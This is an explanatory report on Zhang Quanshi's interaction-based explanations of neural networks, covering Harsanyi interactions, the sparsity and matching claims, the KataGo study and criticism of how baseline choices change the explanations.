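# Criticism and international reception of Zhang Quanshi's interaction-based explanations of neural networks

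## What interaction-based explanation is and what it claims

Interaction-based explanation is a way to explain a trained neural network's output for a particular input. It splits the output into a sum of numbers, each assigned to a set of input parts that act together, such as three words that form a phrase or two patches of an image. Zhang Quanshi, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, has developed the approach with his students and co-authors since about 2020. The John Hopcroft Center's page *Quanshi Zhang* lists him as a tenure-track associate professor and the leader of a group for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. His earlier papers dealt mostly with computer vision, including image networks designed to be interpretable from the start.

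In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 30 papers in what they call a "theory system" of interactions (DNN stands for deep neural network). The group's ambition has grown with its output. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) discuss whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation of a network.

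### The problem

A neural network computes its output from the input using millions or billions of numerical parameters, whose meanings are not labelled. Explaining why a network classed a film review as negative therefore requires a way to describe what the output depended on. A common method is attribution, which gives each part of the input a single score for its importance. This works well for a model that simply adds up its inputs, but neural networks do more than add. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the example "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word carries that meaning alone, so separate scores for "green" and "hand" leave out the effect of the two words occurring together.

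Ren and colleagues also question the fidelity of an established technique that explains a network by fitting a simpler, readable model to its outputs. They object that a good match between the outputs does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way. Their own standard is stricter in one respect, since the explanation should reproduce the network's output both on the original input and on every version of that input with some parts hidden. It should also do so with few terms.

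### Masking the input

The analyst first chooses n input variables, which are units such as words, image patches or table columns that are each kept or masked as a whole. The group usually keeps n at around ten, because the number of combinations doubles with every unit added. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), the group's latest general statement, uses 10 image patches, 10 words or phrases of a prompt, or 9 regions of a three-dimensional object. For images, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, took the ten with the largest average activation as the variables, and left the other blocks unmasked throughout.

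A network requires a value for every input variable, so the analyst represents a variable's absence by replacing it with a baseline value. Li and Zhang used the variable's average over the dataset for tables and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the object's centre for the parts of a three-dimensional shape. For language models, the group replaces a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with a fixed baseline embedding. The choice of baseline affects the resulting numbers, and the group has described the best choice as an open problem.

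A masked sample x_T keeps the input variables in the set T and replaces all the others with their baseline values. An input with n variables has 2^n masked samples, or 1,024 for ten variables, ranging from the untouched input to x_∅, in which every variable is masked.

Finally, the method needs a single number to explain, the scalar output v, so each explanation concerns one network, one input and one chosen output. For a classifier, v is usually the log-odds of the true class, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Log-odds are zero when p is one half and rise without limit as p approaches one. A probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models, with p as the probability of a chosen next token (a word or piece of a word).

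### The Harsanyi interaction

The central quantity comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players produce and share a reward. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in a 1963 paper on bargaining. Here the input variables take the role of the players and the network's output takes the role of the reward. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, first measure each output from the fully masked input,

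u(T) = v(x_T) − v(x_∅),

and then define the interaction effect of a set S of input variables as

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The term u(T) is added if T omits an even number of the variables in S and subtracted if it omits an odd number. For a single variable i, the formula gives u({i}), the change in output when i alone is restored to a fully masked input. For a pair, it gives u({i, j}) − u({i}) − u({j}), the effect of restoring both variables beyond the sum of their separate effects. For three variables, the formula subtracts the outputs for the three pairs and adds back those for the three single variables, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. In general, I(S) is the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset of S accounts for.

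Researchers call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, the Möbius coefficient or the AND interaction. This report uses the term "Harsanyi interaction". An interaction's order is the number of variables in S.

Suppose a network scores short film reviews for positive sentiment, and one review is just the two words "not good".

| Words kept | Output v | Interaction effect of exactly that set |
|---|---|---|
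| none | 0 | none |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 | −3 |

The last effect is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 = −3. "Good" alone raises the score by 2, "not" alone lowers it by 0.5, and the combination lowers it by a further 3. The three effects sum to −0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5, which is the output for the full review.

### Universal matching

That the effects sum to the output is no accident of the example, and it holds for more than the full input. For every set S of variables that the analyst might keep,

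v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{T ⊆ S, T ≠ ∅} I(T).

Under the universal matching theorem, the network's output on a masked sample can be predicted by taking its output on the fully masked input and adding the effects of every interaction whose input variables are all still present. In the conference slides for the group's early paper on the subject, Ren, Li and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I think he is a green hand". Masking "green" removes three interactions that involve the word, including the one between "green" and "hand". Three others remain, including the one between "I" and "think", and their sum gives the network's output on the masked sentence.

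The supplement to *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* proves this by substituting the definition of each effect into the sum and grouping the terms that contain the output on the same masked sample. For every sample that keeps fewer variables than S, plus and minus signs occur equally often, so the terms cancel and only v(x_S) is left. The supplement also proves that no other assignment of effects to sets gives this result for every S. The single-variable effects must equal the single-variable outputs, measured from the fully masked input. These determine the effects of the pairs, which determine those of the triples, and so on. A given network, input, choice of variables and set of baseline values therefore has exactly one decomposition of this type.

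The method needs only the 2^n outputs, so none of its steps depends on the network's architecture or parameters. Ren and colleagues attribute the AND relationship to the network's function as a whole, and state explicitly that a non-zero effect does not mean that some neuron represents the combination. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by its internal features and computations.

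### Sparsity and salience

An exact decomposition may still be useless to a reader, because ten words have 1,023 non-empty subsets and a list of 1,023 numbers is hardly easier to understand than the network. The program therefore rests on a second notion, sparsity, which means that only a few of the 2^n possible interactions have an appreciable effect and the rest are close to zero. The group calls the appreciable ones salient interactions and the rest noisy patterns. If the noisy patterns are small enough, the salient interactions alone approximately reproduce the network's output.

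Whether an interaction counts as salient depends on a threshold that varies from paper to paper. Li and Zhang set it at 5% of the strongest interaction in the same sample. Ren and colleagues used 3% of the average difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked input, and Zhang and colleagues lowered that figure to 2%. Counts of salient interactions from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. In the "not good" example, all three effects pass the 5% test, since 5% of 3 is 0.15, but a two-word input has too few subsets to show whether salient interactions are sparse.

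### AND and OR interactions

A Harsanyi interaction behaves like a logical AND. In the group's standard example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the effect. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, which Li and Zhang wrote as a technical note in 2023, also describes OR interactions, whose effect appears when at least one variable in the set is present. In its example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review, so the effect disappears only when both are masked.

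AND interactions can express an OR relationship, but inefficiently. Suppose, in another invented case, that "boring" alone lowers a score by 1, "disappointing" alone lowers it by 1, and the two together also lower it by only 1. The Harsanyi formula then gives −1 for each word and +1 for the pair, which only cancels the double counting. A single OR interaction of −1 represents the same effect. An OR relationship among m variables becomes 2^m − 1 AND interactions of equal strength, so if any one of ten patches of blue sky were enough to identify the sky, there would be 1,023 of them.

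For this reason the later papers use both kinds. They divide the output on every masked sample into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. The OR formula is the AND formula with presence and absence swapped. The network's outputs do not determine the division, because there are about twice as many effects as outputs to match, and many combinations of effects reproduce the outputs perfectly. The group uses an optimisation procedure to choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute effects, a criterion that tends to push many effects to zero.

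In later versions, Zhang and colleagues require only that the sum of effects come within a small tolerance of the network's output on every masked sample. They set this tolerance equal to their 2% threshold for salience. "Universal matching" can therefore mean either an exact match, which follows algebraically from the Harsanyi formula, or an approximate one, which the optimisation imposes as a constraint.

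### The link to Shapley values

Many readers will know the Shapley value, another borrowing from game theory and one of the most widely used attribution methods. It divides an output among single input variables by averaging, over the possible contexts of other variables, how much the output changes when a given variable joins. Harsanyi interactions are the material from which Shapley values are made. In the main text of the sparse-concepts paper, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, restate the classical result as

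φ(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} I(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1),

where N is the set of all input variables and φ(i) is the Shapley value of variable i. Each interaction effect is shared equally among the variables that take part in it, and a variable's Shapley value is the total of its shares.

For "not good", the Shapley value splits the pair's effect of −3 equally between the words, so "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The two again sum to −1.5. But the 0.5 for "good" combines the word's strongly positive effect alone with its share of a strongly negative interaction, so the group argues for reporting the interactions themselves. Ren and colleagues prove similar formulas for the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, two measures that other researchers had proposed for sets of variables.

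### Harsanyi interactions and multi-order interactions

Not every paper by the group that speaks of "interactions" means Harsanyi interactions. A good part of the earlier work, including papers on robustness to adversarial attack (inputs altered so as to mislead the network) and on generalisation to new data, uses a different measure, the multi-order interaction. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, define it for a pair of variables i and j. They fix a set S of other variables as context and compute

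Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

where v(S) is short for v(x_S). This is how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i in that context. The multi-order interaction of order m, written I^(m)(i, j), is the average of this quantity over all contexts that contain exactly m variables.

The order of a Harsanyi interaction is the number of variables in the interacting set, whereas a multi-order interaction always involves two variables, and its order is the number of variables in the surrounding context S. According to the supplement to the sparse-concepts paper, the two measures are connected because Δv(i, j, S) equals the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all sets made up of i, j and any subset of S. At order zero, where there is no context, the multi-order interaction is the Harsanyi interaction of the pair. At order m, it mixes Harsanyi interactions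 of every order from 2 to m + 2.

A strong multi-order interaction of high order therefore need not involve any complicated combination. If i and j have a joint effect of 1 and take part in no larger interaction, I^(m)(i, j) equals 1 at every order. Deng and colleagues report that networks have strong multi-order interactions of low and high order and weak ones in between. Ren and colleagues, in the paper on the sparsity proof, report that high-order Harsanyi interactions in several language models are close to zero. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different measures. The older, multi-order measure is still in use. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2021 study with the same pairwise definition.

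### The program's three claims

From these definitions, the group argues that the salient interactions are the elementary patterns by which a network arrives at its output. It first called them "interactive concepts" and "causal patterns", then "interaction primitives" and, most recently, "symbolic patterns". Within the group, Ren and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network, and Zhang and colleagues grant that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does. The group's case rests on three claims.

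**Exact matching.** For any input, the interaction effects add up to the network's output on each of the 2^n masked samples of that input. The group presents this as a theorem and as its guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

The sparsity claim is that a well-trained network has only a small number of salient interactions on a given input, typically tens of them when the input has about ten variables, and that these are enough to approximate the network's output however the input is masked. The group reports finding this in experiments on many kinds of network and proving it under stated conditions on how the output changes as more of the input is masked.

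The third property is transfer across samples, which means that interactions that are salient in one input tend to be salient in other inputs of the same class. Li and Zhang wanted this property because the effects I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right on each sample. If so, a combination found in one picture of a motorbike, such as the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame, would probably not appear in another. They report that such combinations do recur and usually push the output in the same direction.

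## The program's case that networks encode a few symbolic interactions

### Why the group wanted a new foundation

Before Zhang's group began its work, explainable AI had produced many ways to show what a network responds to, such as heat maps over an image. The group objects that these methods lacked a mathematical standard for judging whether an explanation is true of the network. In their first-principles article, Zhou and colleagues write that most explanation methods are "designed in an empirical manner". In the slides for the paper on learning dynamics, Ren and colleagues say that earlier definitions of a network's concepts rested on "intuition and empirical observation". Huiqi Deng, a co-author of the sparse-concepts paper who now teaches at Xi'an Jiaotong University, opened a talk by questioning the reliability of existing explanations (Deng 2025, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference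 Logic & Representation*).

In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe what people would need from an explanation before relying on it in high-stakes decisions. The explanation should consist of patterns that can be listed and counted, and both theory and experiment should support its accuracy. When the network makes a mistake, the explanation should identify the patterns responsible, with a clear mathematical link to the wrong output.

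### Why axioms, matching and sparsity should count as faithfulness

The group makes its central argument in the sparse-concepts paper, which Ren and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. They describe an explanation as a causal graph with three layers: the input variables, the interactions between them, and the output. "Causal" here refers to the mathematical relation between the network's input and output, not to causes in the world that the data describe.

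The axioms restrict how an analyst may calculate the effects. Harsanyi interactions satisfy seven of them, including linearity (if one model's output is the sum of two others, so are its interactions) and symmetry (variables that behave identically in every context have identical effects). Ren and colleagues considered using an optimiser to find the effects that best reproduce the outputs, but objected that such effects "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings". They therefore deleted weak interactions and left the values of the rest unchanged.

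The second part of the argument is that the graph exactly predicts the network's output on every masked sample. Ren and colleagues infer from this that the graph follows the same logic as the network, and they point out that common attribution methods cannot make these predictions.

Every function of ten on-off variables has an exact decomposition, even one with random values, so matching a network's outputs cannot by itself show that the network has learned anything orderly. The case therefore also needs sparsity. Only some functions reduce to a few large effects, and if trained networks regularly do, that is a property of the networks. The group then uses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation, to justify treating those few effects as the network's elementary patterns.

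The part of the case that rests on axioms has become weaker since 2023. Zhang and colleagues now choose AND and OR effects by optimisation, which is closer to the free search that Ren and colleagues rejected, although the effects must still take AND or OR form. This tension comes from comparing the two papers, not from a published critic.

### Sparse concepts in trained networks

For the CVPR paper, Ren and colleagues trained small text networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews and the grammar of sentences. They also trained image networks on handwritten digits and faces, and simpler networks on tables about census income, bicycle hire and television news. The inputs in their sparsity plots had 8 to 12 variables, which gives up to 4,096 possible sets of variables. For most networks, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output.

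To test whether the method finds the right patterns, the researchers used functions whose patterns were already known, such as y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. Each variable is 0 or 1, so each product is an AND relationship. They then measured the overlap between the true patterns and the strongest ones each method found, with 1 as a perfect score. On one collection of such functions, Harsanyi interactions scored 1.00, against 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index. This is expected, because the Harsanyi formula recovers such products by construction. In a harder test, using networks trained to imitate AND-OR functions, Harsanyi interactions scored 0.97 and 0.98, against 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index.

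Ren and colleagues also compared errors across masked samples. For a five-layer network trained on the television data, the mean squared error was about 10⁻¹¹ for Harsanyi interactions and 125.5 for Shapley values. The theorem guarantees zero error for Harsanyi interactions, so the first figure confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence about the network. The second shows how much single-variable scores leave out.

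The paper also reports a less favourable result from comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. The similarity of their interaction strengths was scored from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, five-layer networks scored only 0.37 on the television data and 0.25 on the census data, so networks trained on the same task can have full sets of interactions that differ considerably. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.50 and made the interactions sparser.

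### Four tests of trustworthiness

In a 2023 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and Zhang used four tests to check whether interactions are more than a mathematical transformation of a network's output. The networks' tasks included tic-tac-toe endgames, locating a device indoors from wifi signals, recognising the digit three, spotting eyeglasses, telling birds from background, and classifying three-dimensional objects by 8 to 10 labelled parts.

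| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Interactions above 5% of the strongest | About 20–80 per input |
| Transfer between inputs | Share of an input's salient interactions that appear in a list of the most frequent ones for its class | Lists of 30–100 usually covered more than 60–80% |
| Transfer between networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 50–95%, rising with strength |
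| Consistent direction | Share of inputs on which a salient interaction pushes the output the same way | Usually above 80% on average |

Random sets of interactions overlapped by less than 5% between networks, so the 50–95% is far above chance. However, the random sets were drawn from all 2^n possibilities and were not matched to the real ones by order. If both networks encode mostly low-order interactions, that alone could produce some of the overlap. This reservation comes from the design of the comparison, not from a published objection. The direction score also cannot fall below 50%, because it counts whichever direction is more common.

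The strongest evidence in Li and Zhang's paper comes from cases where the tests fail. They gave some of the wifi training data wrong labels and, separately, added noise to the signals. Both changes made the interactions transfer less well and push the output less consistently. Li and Zhang also coloured every bird blue and every background red, so that networks could solve the task by colour alone, and these networks relied less on combinations of image patches. In all these cases the interactions still summed exactly to the output, so transfer and consistency measure something that the algebra does not guarantee. Li and Zhang acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that networks learn transferable concepts, and that such a proof may not exist.

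In 2026, Zhang and colleagues again tested whether interactions transfer between inputs. For 50 images of faces with glasses, each divided into nine parts, a list of 100 interactions covered an average of 83.0% of the salient interactions in each image. For 100 images of motorbikes, a list of the same length covered 68.7%. Nine parts allow about a thousand AND and OR interactions, so each list held about a tenth of them.

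### Interactions shared by different networks

Adding OR interactions made the explanations shorter but less certain. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five on-off variables. One can describe the same function exactly with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or with six AND interactions.

Chen and colleagues found that this ambiguity matters in practice. They ran the usual search for the sparsest interactions twice on the same sentence and the same BERT language model, which was trained to classify sentiment, using different starting values. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%. The researchers conclude that sparsity "is not enough" and that a faithful pattern should also appear in other networks trained for the same task.

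Their new procedure extracts interactions from several networks together. For each set of variables, the main penalty depends only on the largest effect in any of the networks. If one network has a strong interaction between "black" and "dog", the procedure can assign the same interaction to another network at no extra main cost. A smaller penalty on all effects discourages redundant ones. In symbols, the procedure minimises

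Σ_S max_i |I_and^(i)(S)| + Σ_S max_i |I_or^(i)(S)| + α Σ_i Σ_S (|I_and^(i)(S)| + |I_or^(i)(S)|),

where i runs over the networks and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the smaller penalty.

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT on film reviews, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on predicting the next word, and the image networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on recognising the digit three. In each case, the new procedure found a larger share of interactions common to both networks than the old one did, though its results were slightly less sparse. Low-order interactions were more likely to be common. They suggest that well-trained networks may converge on a set of "ultimate interactions" for a task.

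The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The procedure rewards overlap and assumes that the networks divide their outputs between AND and OR effects in similar ways, so some of the improvement comes from the method itself. The experiment does show that two quite different networks can have a largely common description that still matches their outputs, but not that each network actually uses that description. This, too, is an analysis of the paper rather than a published criticism.

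### The Go study

The work on Go addresses a more ambitious question, whether people can learn from the patterns in a network that outperforms them. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) analysed the value network of KataGo, a free Go program that has beaten top players. This network estimates each side's chance of winning from a board position. They let KataGo play both sides, chose five white and five black stones as the ten input variables, and left the other stones in place. They masked a stone by removing it from the board. The output was the log-odds of a win for White.

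Between 80% and 85% of the interactions had negligible effects, but most of the salient ones involved many stones. This was a problem for teaching, because a pattern of eight stones probably occurs in only one position. Zhou and colleagues traced these large patterns to masked boards with very unequal numbers of white and black stones, which rarely occur in real games. They corrected the score for this imbalance and proposed an extra penalty on interactions of six or more stones. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of the effects extracted by the revised method were small.

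A single position still produced about 100 to 250 interactions, too many to teach. The authors therefore looked for coalitions, groups of stones that recur in several interactions, and gave each coalition T the score

φ(T) = Σ_{S ⊇ T} (|T| / |S|) [I_and(S) + I_or(S)].

A coalition of three stones receives three fifths of the effect of any five-stone interaction that contains it. With guidance from professional players, the authors marked 50 coalitions for analysis and illustrate 16 of them, from four games.

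Some scores matched the players' judgement. In one position, adding a particular white stone to a group lowered the group's score, and the players considered that stone a low-value move. In another, they agreed that a stone was wasted because of the shape already around it. But they were confused by two coalitions that shared two stones, one scoring +1.00 in White's favour and the other −1.15 in Black's.

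The authors present such conflicts as new insights into Go. A conflict could equally be an artefact of removing stones or of how the method divides up the output, and the players' comments cannot show which. The professionals were co-authors of the paper. Their comments show that some of the patterns make sense to experts, but the study did not test whether learning the unfamiliar ones improved anyone's play.

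### A common account of fourteen attribution methods

The group also argues that interactions can explain how other explanation methods work. In a 2024 journal article on "Taylor interactions", Deng, Zou and colleagues analysed fourteen attribution methods based on different principles. According to Li and Zhang's summary, each method's scores amount to a particular way of allocating interaction effects to single input variables.

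In the "not good" example, Shapley values split the pair's effect of −3 equally between the words. Occlusion, another common method, scores a word by how much masking it in the full input changes the output. This adds the whole −3 to each word's separate effect (−0.5 and 2), giving −3.5 for "not" and −1 for "good". The occlusion scores sum to −4.5 although the output is −1.5, because they count the pair's effect twice. Writing both sets of scores in terms of interactions shows that the methods differ only in how they assign the pair's effect to the words.

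Shen and colleagues say that this allows fair comparisons between methods built on different intuitions. The advantage is real, but it offers limited support for the claims about sparsity and concepts because it does not depend on them. Attribution methods could share a vocabulary even if networks did not compute with interactions. The group similarly claims to unify twelve methods for making adversarial attacks transfer from one network to another, arguing that they all reduce interactions between parts of the attack.

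### Learning dynamics and first principles

The group's more recent work concerns how interactions change during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 image network for 256 passes through its data and measured interactions on 200 images. At first, the network weakened medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened low-order ones. Later, as it began to overfit (to learn details of the training data that do not hold for new data), the higher-order interactions grew again. Ren and colleagues had already offered a mathematical proof of these two phases in 2024. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) uses the two phases to estimate when a network starts to overfit on an individual input.

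To connect order with generalisation, Zhang and colleagues trained one network on each half of a training set. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second with the same sign. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect was, which fits the account of overfitting. Overall, though, only 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect was generalisable, so most of the interaction effect in the fully trained network was specific to its half of the data.

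Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, followed individual interactions through training. They replaced words and patches with the ten main directions in which a network's internal features varied. This made the interactions much sparser but harder to read, because a direction in feature space has no obvious meaning, and they concede that their interactions have "mixed semantics". They then sorted the interactions into five types: reliable, withdrawn, forgotten, betraying (which switch to the opposite effect) and fluctuating.

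These results underlie the first-principles claim. In a 2025 article labelled a "Personal View", Zhou and colleagues give four grounds for it: interactions rest on axioms, account for several phenomena in deep learning (including generalisation and sensitivity to adversarial attack), unify existing methods, and explain learning dynamics. The article's keywords and Chinese title call the framework the "theory of equivalent interactions". Zhou and colleagues still say that whether a first-principles explanation exists is an open problem. Their evidence is stronger for a regular association between order and overfitting than for the view that interactions cause overfitting.

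Papers in 2026 extended the method to practical questions about language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examines why small changes of wording alter a model's answers. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* examines further training on example answers, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* examines training one model on another's outputs. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* covers the removal of parameters. All four use the group's definitions, so they show the method's range more than they test its foundations. Zhang and colleagues hope that people will eventually inspect and adjust a network's patterns directly, which they call "communicative learning".

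### The limits the group admits

The group's papers are often more cautious than their titles. Li and Zhang write at the end of their paper that it is "still hard to say that the interaction concept is an essential explanation". Ren and colleagues call the method in the CVPR paper "far from a computationally efficient explanation". Zhang and colleagues say that the phrases a language model appears to use may differ from human intuition, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

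Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can define a human concept mathematically, so there is no accepted definition of a concept in a network either. They nevertheless regard the group's theorems as convincing evidence that interactions are a network's symbolic primitives, "if we ignore cognitive issues". This qualification limits the word "concept" to a mathematical role, so an interaction can meet all the group's criteria without corresponding to anything a person would recognise as an idea.

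The same paper lists four unsolved problems: explaining a network's learning dynamics concisely, identifying where it uses logical reasoning, evaluating and learning from its detailed interaction logic, and extracting generalisable interactions that could improve performance. Li and Zhang gave much the same list a year earlier. The group has since concentrated on learning dynamics. The logical reasoning problem is harder to set aside, because the program claims more broadly that interactions reveal a network's inference logic.

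Others dispute this case on five points. They question how far the choice of baseline values determines the interactions, and whether outputs on masked inputs, which can be unlike anything in the training data, are good evidence about outputs on ordinary inputs. They also question whether real networks meet the conditions of the sparsity proof, whether the calculation is feasible and stable for more than a handful of variables, and whether a short sum that reproduces a network's outputs shows how the network reasons. The questions about baselines and masked inputs apply to any method that explains a network by hiding parts of its input, while the one about the sparsity proof is specific to the work of Zhang's group.

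## How the choice of baseline changes the explanation

The game theory behind Harsanyi interactions assumes that a player either joins a group or stays out. A neural network has no built-in way to leave out an input variable, so the analyst has to pick a baseline value to represent its absence, and neither the network nor the mathematics determines which value to use. Black, grey and blurred patches all hide part of a photograph, but a network may respond differently to each. Since interactions are sums and differences of outputs on masked samples, a different baseline generally produces a different set of interactions for the same network and input.

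### One function with two explanations

Suppose the function is v = x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. The table shows the results of applying the Harsanyi formula with two baselines.

| Variables kept | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Effect | Output, baseline (1, 1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 (constant) |
| x₁ | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 |
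| x₁ and x₂ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

With baseline (0, 0), neither variable has any effect alone, and the pair has a joint effect of 6. With baseline (1, 1), the constant term is 1, the variables have separate effects of 1 and 2, and the joint effect is only 2. The Shapley values also change, from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3.

Multiplying out gives the general rule. For any baseline (b₁, b₂),

x₁x₂ = b₁b₂ + (x₁ − b₁)b₂ + b₁(x₂ − b₂) + (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂),

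where the four terms are the constant, the two single effects and the joint effect. By moving the baseline, an analyst can give the joint effect any size. If the baseline is (2, 3), the input itself, all three effects vanish and only a constant of 6 remains.

Universal matching holds for every baseline, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The group accepts this, and Ren and colleagues point out in the sparse-concepts paper that changing the baseline changes only the strength of the effects, while the matching error always stays at zero.

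The two explanations do not contradict each other, since one compares the input with (0, 0) and the other compares it with (1, 1). That is enough for an analyst who has a particular comparison in mind. It does less to defend the claim that salient interactions are the patterns a network itself uses, because "these variables matter only in combination" is true in only one column, even though the function is the same in both.

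### What the common baselines assume

A zero baseline treats zero as neutral. This is plausible for the black background of a handwritten digit, but in a photograph it produces a black patch. A mean baseline treats the dataset average as uninformative, although a grey patch can form new edges with its surroundings, and an average age or income is an ordinary value that a network may well respond to. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes and colours. Any of these baselines can also produce inputs unlike the training data.

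Other methods average the network's output over many replacement values for the hidden variables. Random sampling draws these values from the dataset without regard to the visible variables. Conditional sampling draws values that fit the visible variables, so the completed inputs look more natural, but correlations in the data then enter the explanation of the network.

Suppose a network's output is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At the input (1, 1), conditional sampling gives an average output of 0.5 when both variables are hidden and 1 otherwise, because either variable reveals the other. The Harsanyi formula then assigns 0.5 to x₁, 0.5 to x₂ and −0.5 to the pair, even though the network's output does not depend on x₂.

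*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, is the group's main reply to the baseline problem. The researchers compared several baselines on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 20 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and masked random squares. They then added up the strength of all interactions in the masked image, subtracted the total for an image of white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. A low ratio, R, means that masking removed most of the original interactions and created few new ones.

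| Baseline | Assumption | R, digits | R, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero carries no information | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | The average carries no information | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | The information lies in fine detail | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditionally sampled | A model of the data can fill the gaps | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | The fewest interactions give the true explanation | 0.22 | 0.12 |

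Of the conventional baselines, the mean does best on digits and worst on photographs, so none does best on both. The zero baseline has a ratio above 1 on digits, which means the masked images contained more interaction strength than the originals even after the correction for noise. This is a problem for the group because Li and Zhang used zero baselines for digits in their tests of trustworthiness. The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both datasets, but the group designed its learning procedure to reduce interactions, so measuring interaction strength doesn't test it independently.

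### The same dispute over Shapley values

Most of the published argument about baselines concerns Shapley values, especially SHAP, a popular method for estimating them. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren and Hahn (2022) describe how SHAP builds its inputs by switching each variable between its actual value and a baseline value. Three variables give eight such inputs, which are the same masked samples from which Zhang's group would compute Harsanyi interactions. Herren and Hahn trace much of the difficulty with SHAP to the choice of distribution that supplies the baselines. They also report a view in this literature that the method is sound and users must decide which version of the Shapley value suits their problem.

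SHAP users commonly average over several baselines. Analysts could average interactions the same way, since interactions are linear in the network's outputs. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives a constant of 0.5, single effects of 0.5 and 1, and a joint effect of 4. The result still depends on which baselines the analyst chooses, and it is less sparse than the explanation from (0, 0) alone.

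In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examines how sampled baselines can mislead. In Lu's main example, a BERT language model classed the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In the ranking that Lu treats as faithful to the model, "plot" contributed more to this result than any word except "confusing". But conditional sampling produced comparisons that suggested the opposite. The model gave "practice is fun but brief" a negative probability of 0.51 and "plot is fun but brief" only 0.03, so restoring "plot" seemed to make the review much less negative. This comparison is misleading because "practice" has a strong influence of its own, and "plot" should be compared with no word at all.

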